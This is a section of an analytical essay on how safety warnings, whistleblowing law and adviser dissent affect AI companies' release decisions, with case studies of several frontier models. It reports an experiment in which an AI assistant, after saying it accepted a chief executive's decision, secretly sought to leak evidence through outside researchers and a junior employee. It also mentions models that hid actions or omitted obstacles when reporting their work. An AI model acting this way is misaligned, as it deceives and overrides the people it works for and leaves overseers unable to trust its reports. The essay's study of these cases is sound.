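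Anonymous reporting protects people who fear for their jobs, but it works badly in a small team. If only four people ran a test, executives can guess who complained about it. An anonymous report is also harder to follow up, because nobody can ask the author what a log means. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them unnamed, published an open letter asking for an anonymous route to boards and regulators. There seems to be no public case of an anonymous internal report changing a release, though a success would probably stay secret.

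### What the law protects

California has since required the largest developers to have such a channel, under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants |
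| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company's internal channel or a public authority |
| Going to the press | Not protected by the act | Protected if earlier reports led to no proper action, or in special cases such as imminent danger to the public |
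| Anonymous reports | Large developers must accept them, update the reporter monthly and inform directors quarterly | Each member state decides whether companies must accept them |
| If the company punishes the reporter | Once the employee shows that the report contributed, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The company must prove that it had other good reasons |

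The Californian act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and the model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition covers a researcher's concern that a model could help build such a weapon, but not a concern that a chatbot will make thousands of lonely people dependent on it, because that harm would not come from a single incident. Other Californian law protects employees who report suspected crimes and breaches of regulations, but some dangerous products break no law or regulation.

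The European directive covers more people and can protect those who warn the public. But most of the staff who test the leading models work in the United States, and it is uncertain how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco dismissed by an American company. Because the directive covers breaches of law, a European employee who thinks a lawful release is unwise would also have trouble relying on it.

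### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, a vice president who had objected to adult mode, in the first days after SB 53 took effect. She had been on a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she had created a mentoring programme for women at the company. OpenAI gave discrimination as its reason, which she denies, and the company denies that her objections played a part.

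We cannot tell from the order of events who is right. People who object to a product can also break workplace rules, and a company that wants to remove a critic can look for a rule the critic has broken. Under the test in SB 53, she would first have to show that her objection contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She would probably never reach that test, because her reported warnings were about harm to children, which does not resemble a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

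No account credits her with OpenAI's later decision to shelve the feature. Her colleagues learned that a senior opponent of the project had left under an accusation, and they may have become more careful about objecting even if OpenAI was telling the truth.

### Going to a regulator

Regulators can demand documents, but they need to know which ones to ask for, and that can be difficult. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office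 and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

If the allegation is accurate, an employee who could point investigators to the right incident reports would help them a great deal. SB 53 protects this kind of disclosure when the employee's job and the danger both fit its definitions.

Going to a regulator is slow. California sued four months after the breach, and a court may take years to decide. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged them from talking to regulators. The complaint drew attention from Congress and helped the case for stronger protection, but it did not delay a model's release. An adviser who goes to a regulator will usually influence the company's later releases rather than the one that prompted the report, unless the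 regulator acts as fast as the Commerce Department did over Fable 5.

### Resigning and warning the public

Resigning makes an adviser's warning more believable because the adviser gives up a well-paid job to deliver it. In the theory of biased advice, executives discount warnings that advisers lose nothing by giving. But an adviser can resign only once, and there is then one fewer person to object at the next launch meeting.

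Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, quit in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI broke up his team. Less than two weeks later the board created the Safety and Security Committee, though it may have planned to do so before he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, which made it safer for other people to speak. This is the clearest achievement of any resignation at the company, though neither departure is known to have delayed a model.

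A threat to leave would be much stronger if many people made it together. In 2023, OpenAI's employees did this and reversed the board's dismissal of the chief executive in five days. No AI company's staff are known to have made such a threat over a release, perhaps because they rarely agree that a model is too dangerous. At OpenAI, by contrast, most employees wanted the chief executive back and held shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

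Public warnings mostly work by giving other people, such as regulators or investors, a reason to act, so they can matter even if executives ignore them. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" to argue that the court should act. But someone who quotes confidential test results in a warning may lose their job and be sued.

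### An AI assistant that would not drop the matter

AI companies increasingly use their own models to check safety work, so an adviser may now be a model. In July 2026 Anthropic published research on what such a model might do when overruled. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes the scenario, in which researchers named Claude Opus 4.5 Atlas and placed it in an imaginary safety team at Anthropic. It could see staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions were to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

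The researchers led Atlas to conflicting results from a safety test of an upcoming model. Atlas told the team, then emailed the chief executive, a simulated Dario Amodei, to make sure he had seen all the evidence. He replied that he had reviewed it and decided to go ahead. Atlas wrote back that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, and encouraged and helped her to leak it.

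No such leak happened at Anthropic, and the result does not show how often Claude would do this in a real office. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can build such scenarios to get a particular outcome. He also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to present its models as dangerous. Anthropic called the behaviour clearly misaligned. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, worried more about who would be held responsible for the leak than about the motive, since nobody had told Atlas to do it and Jenny had acted largely on what Atlas gave her.

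Until the chief executive replied, Atlas did what a good adviser should. It found the contradiction, told its colleagues and made sure the decision-maker had the evidence. An adviser can insist on being heard, but one who keeps acting until the decision changes has taken over the decision. O'Connor and Scolese stayed within that limit when they recorded their refusal and let Griffin take responsibility for the launch.

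Human employees may sometimes be right to cross that line, and whistleblower laws exist because executives can be wrong or dishonest. Those laws set conditions, such as reasonable grounds for the belief and disclosure to a suitable authority, and the person who reports takes a personal risk. Atlas told the chief executive that it accepted his decision but secretly worked against it, taking no risk itself and leaving Jenny exposed to the consequences. SB 53 might have protected her if she had taken the same evidence to California's attorney general, but it would not have covered a leak to outside researchers.

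Behaviour like this would also make later warnings harder to give. An executive who expects an assistant to pass on whatever it finds will stop giving it access to the test results, and may become more guarded with human advisers too. An AI company can avoid some of this by deciding beforehand who may receive an assistant's unresolved concerns, such as a named member of the board's safety committee, and by having the assistant take them no further.

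## How to judge whether the evidence made the difference

When a company holds a model back after an adviser has objected, the objection may not be the reason. Companies have other reasons to delay, and they rarely publish enough for outsiders to be sure which one mattered. Nobody can repeat the decision without the evidence to see whether the outcome changes, so outsiders have to infer the answer from dates, costs and the other pressures on the company.

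### Five questions to ask in order

An outsider should first ask whether the company ever planned to release the model. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release the model. The higher risk could have kept Model 2 off the market only if Anthropic had once planned to release it.

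If there was a plan, the next question is whether the evidence reached the decision-maker before the decision. Publication dates are a poor guide to this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, the day the release began, but according to its change log, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health tests on September 22 because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. The card now contains scores that the executives presumably did not have when they approved the launch.

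The outsider can then compare the planned date, customers, model abilities and safeguards with the actual ones. Even if the plan didn't change, the company may have made a change earlier, as Anthropic did when it chose stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had that model's results.

The next factor is how much the change cost the company. A company will make a free change for almost any reason, so we can infer little from one. If the change lost the company revenue, something outweighed that loss, but we can't tell from the cost alone what it was.

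The last question is whether another reason would have been enough by itself. In the earlier worked example, the company releases its model after an alarm because the benefit of 50 exceeds its own expected loss of about 28. Suppose a chip shortage limits the number of customers it can serve, so the release is worth only 20. Without a test, the expected loss is 4, and the company still releases the model. After an alarm, the expected loss of about 28 exceeds the benefit, and the company holds the model back.

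Neither the shortage nor the alarm alone would have stopped this release. The alarm still made the difference, because without it the company would have released the model. If the shortage had made the release unprofitable, the company would have held the model back whatever the test found. A sceptic who finds a second motive therefore also has to argue that it would have been enough to stop the release by itself.

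### The traces of other reasons

| Rival reason | Trace it would leave | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | Usage limits, high prices, and a wider release when new chips arrive | Limits on what customers may ask, whatever the volume |
| Technical failure | Missed milestones and poor results on ordinary tasks | The model does most jobs better than the one on sale |
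| Legal exposure | A lawsuit or subpoena shortly before the change, about the same harm | The change deals with a danger that no lawsuit has raised |
| Investors | Objections about profit or reputation, often near a funding round | Investors wanted the launch |
| Government pressure | A letter, order or meeting, and similar changes at rival companies | The company acted before it told officials |
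| Publicity | A critical news story just before the change, or a prominent announcement with little detail | The company bears costs that it does not advertise |

A lab can make the same deployment decision for different reasons. It could release a model to only a few customers out of caution or because it is short of chips, so the limited release doesn't show which reason applied. Clues are useful when only one explanation would lead us to expect them.

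### Do warnings serve as marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Mythos Preview gave sceptics grounds for suspicion. When Anthropic's stock-market listing was still a rumour, Fortune (2026) wrote that the model outperformed its competitors on the company's own benchmarks and that restricting it had brought Anthropic closer to some of the biggest technology companies. A summary of another article, *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, lists strategic incentives to limit distribution alongside safety and computing power.

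Delaying a release costs revenue, but sometimes not much. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had reached $30 billion by early April, after a 58% rise in March alone, without wide sales of Mythos. A company growing that fast may lose little by waiting, especially if it lacks the chips to serve more people. Waiting can also save money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, in a passage quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that abilities discovered after a release could force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense".

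Commercial disadvantages that a company would rather not advertise are better evidence of its motives. Storing customers' data for longer doesn't attract buyers, and Zvi Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable 5 customers' data among the reasons the company struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

Labs also compete to interrupt their customers less. When Anthropic released new models in September, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate tasks (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic would be unlikely to advertise fewer interruptions if it thought strict safeguards attracted buyers.

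Anthropic's prospectus is a useful place to check whether the company uses talk of danger to attract investors. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks this one plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect alarm to sell shares, so marketing explains dramatic announcements better than it explains expensive safeguards.

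### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview case is weakest on whether Anthropic had planned a release. The company had not announced a date for general access. gentic.news, a weak source, reports from leaked information that Anthropic needed large gains in efficiency before it could launch the model. If that is accurate, a general release in April may never have been possible.

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains why a chip shortage matters even to a rich company. Big cloud providers have to choose which customers to serve and how much computing power to keep for themselves, so using a chip for one purpose means giving up whatever else it could have done. In April some Claude users suspected that Anthropic had reduced the quality of their service to free chips for Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic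 said it had changed a default setting but denied that computing power or Mythos was the reason.

The order of events is also unclear. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* points out that partners had the model for several weeks before April 7, so Anthropic chose them before it published its reasons. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the restriction to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says the company withheld the model because of its hacking skill, not concerns about its alignment. An outsider therefore has to judge each finding separately. The hacking results may have changed the decision about public release, while the evidence that early versions had hidden their actions did not stop staff or partners from using the model.

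A shortage of chips would explain the small number of customers and the high price of $125 per million output tokens, but not why Anthropic chose companies that maintain critical software and allowed them to use the model only for security work.

The two explanations overlap again in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, an unsigned digest, describes a theory that new computing deals made the release possible. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years from May. But it didn't expect full capacity from SpaceXAI, another large supplier, until December, so the shortage had probably not ended by June. Anthropic also blocked hacking requests in Fable 5, which it would not have needed to do if a lack of chips were the only problem. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune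 that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards, which leaves room for other reasons.

The hacking results probably determined who could use Mythos Preview and for what. It is much less certain whether Anthropic would have released it to everyone in April without those results.

### Adult mode

OpenAI kept to its plan for adult mode after its council objected in January, so the advice did not change the decision then. This conclusion is firmer than those in the other three cases.

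By March, there was evidence that investor concerns, lawsuits, training problems and a change of strategy had each given the lab a reason to shelve the feature, and any two of these reasons might have been enough. The lab also had little to lose by shelving it if the investors were right that its upside was small.

The messages investors sent to OpenAI would help show whether the council's warning influenced the company through those investors. It did if the investors cited the council or the error rate of the age checks, and it probably did not if they wrote only about profit.

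### GPT-6 Astra

The timing suggests most clearly in Astra's case that the evidence made the difference. OpenAI restricted work on the model as soon as it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, even though this hindered its research and later its customers.

The strongest rival explanation is the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that Astra had no part in the breach, so the breach explains the wider pause in training better than it explains the restrictions on Astra. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. The wish to keep researchers could explain a general pause, but not why OpenAI applied its strictest rules to one model because of one danger.

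Concerns about investors alone do not explain OpenAI's pause well either. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August, but only OpenAI paused. Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The restrictions and the extra monitoring therefore very probably would not have happened without the finding. There is no sign that it ever came close to getting the release cancelled.

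### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, the decision came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where it has presented new products in the past, and the company gave no new date. It also had to admit that the model misled its users, which few companies would want to publicize.

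An ordinary technical failure probably doesn't explain the cancellation, because the model did many jobs better than GPT-6 Astra. But a model that misreports its own work is a defective product as well as a risk, and OpenAI might have cancelled it just to avoid angry customers. The test results would still have made the difference in that case, but the cancellation would be weaker evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

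The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later helps check the stated reason. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), its system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol more often omit obstacles they met when describing their work. OpenAI was still investigating the cause. It released GPT-6.2 even though this problem resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

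One innocent explanation is that leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result. Another is that GPT-6.2 may have done much better at staying within its authority. Bad publicity may also have mattered more in September than OpenAI said, since the press was then reporting that the company's agents had probed government websites. By November, commercial pressure was strong too. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. Scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same two tests would resolve much of the doubt.

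| Case | Plan and timing | Change and cost | Strongest rival reason | Was the evidence pivotal? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No public date for general access; order of events unclear | Selected partners only; some lost sales | Scarce computing power | Yes, for who could use it and for what | Medium |
| Adult mode, January | Launch planned; warnings came first | None | None needed | No | High |
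| Adult mode, March | Launch postponed but still planned; warnings came first | Shelved; possibly little lost | Investors and lawsuits | Perhaps, through the investors | Low |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release in preparation; finding came first | Tighter controls; slower research and interrupted customers | The Hugging Face breach | Yes for the safeguards, no for the release itself | High |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release planned; tests came first | Cancelled; several weeks without an upgrade | Publicity about OpenAI's agents | Probably | Medium |

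The confidence levels are judgements that depend heavily on what the companies have said about themselves, and a leaked document could change any of them.

### When the release goes ahead

People make the opposite mistake when they conclude from a launch that the company ignored its advisers. In the worked example, a company that holds a model back after every alarm still releases 886 models out of 1,000, including four dangerous ones that the test missed. The company followed its evidence every time, so neither a release nor a later disaster proves that it ignored a warning.

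The evidence may also have changed the product without changing the launch date, so the date alone is not enough to judge its influence. GPT-6.2 Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. In an OpenAI test on recent browser flaws, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, and admits that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

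The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* asks whether a model that blocks fewer than 5% of sessions can prevent serious attacks. We can't tell from the percentage alone, because most people never ask for help with an attack. The share of harmful requests that get through is a more useful figure.

A short delay doesn't prove neglect either. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and that no fixed delay suits every model. By her standard, 25 days of extra testing could be ample for one model but dangerously short for another.

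An outsider who accuses a company of ignoring evidence should be able to show that the decision-maker received it, that under the company's own standards it justified a different choice, and that neither the release nor the safeguards changed. Google's launch of Bard doesn't meet the first condition, because the reviewers' recommendation apparently never reached the senior leaders. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a stronger case, but the people who approved it may not have heard the specific complaint about sycophancy.

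### The records that would settle it

Five records would permit a much firmer verdict, provided that someone dated them at the time.

| Record | What it would settle | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| The advisers' recommendation | Whether the warning came before the decision, and what it asked for | Summaries, or leaks |
| The launch date planned before testing | Whether there was a plan to change | Announcements and press reports |
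| The options considered | Whether executives rejected a cheaper or safer response | Very little |
| The written reasons | Which finding the company says changed its mind | System cards and risk reports |
| Any dissent | Whether the people who did the tests agreed | Leaks and court filings |

System cards are most informative about the evidence. The card for GPT-6 Astra has about 70 pages on subjects such as deception, obedience to restrictions and outside tests before it reaches the dangers that OpenAI's framework covers. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a section on how the company made the release decision. But a company writes its card after deciding, so the card is a poor substitute for the recommendation that executives read. Dated change logs like OpenAI's help readers reconstruct what the company knew at launch.

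Risk reports include more about the reasons for deployment decisions, but Anthropic's follow a regular schedule and may not describe the choice to release or delay a particular model.

Disclosure laws fill only some of the gaps in the public record. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), European rules require companies' model reports to give the reasons for proceeding with deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Both duties apply to models that go ahead, so a company that cancels a model before release may never have to make these disclosures. The public record can therefore be least complete in cases where evidence of danger had the greatest effect.

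Internal deployment is even harder to judge. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to let their own staff use a model, and that some researchers suspect these decisions have few formal controls. They also note that developers in other safety-critical fields often have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce the risk any further. A similar duty would require AI companies to record the alternatives they rejected.

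Companies could supply the missing records without giving away secrets. Before testing begins, a company could deposit its planned launch date and release conditions with an outside auditor. The auditor could add the advisers' recommendation and any dissent before the executives decide, then publish a redacted version of the file a year later. Researchers could use these files to count how often executives follow such advice, as they already do with the FDA's drug panels. But staff who expect strangers to read the file may raise their real objections only in private, and the record would then make the company look more united than it was.
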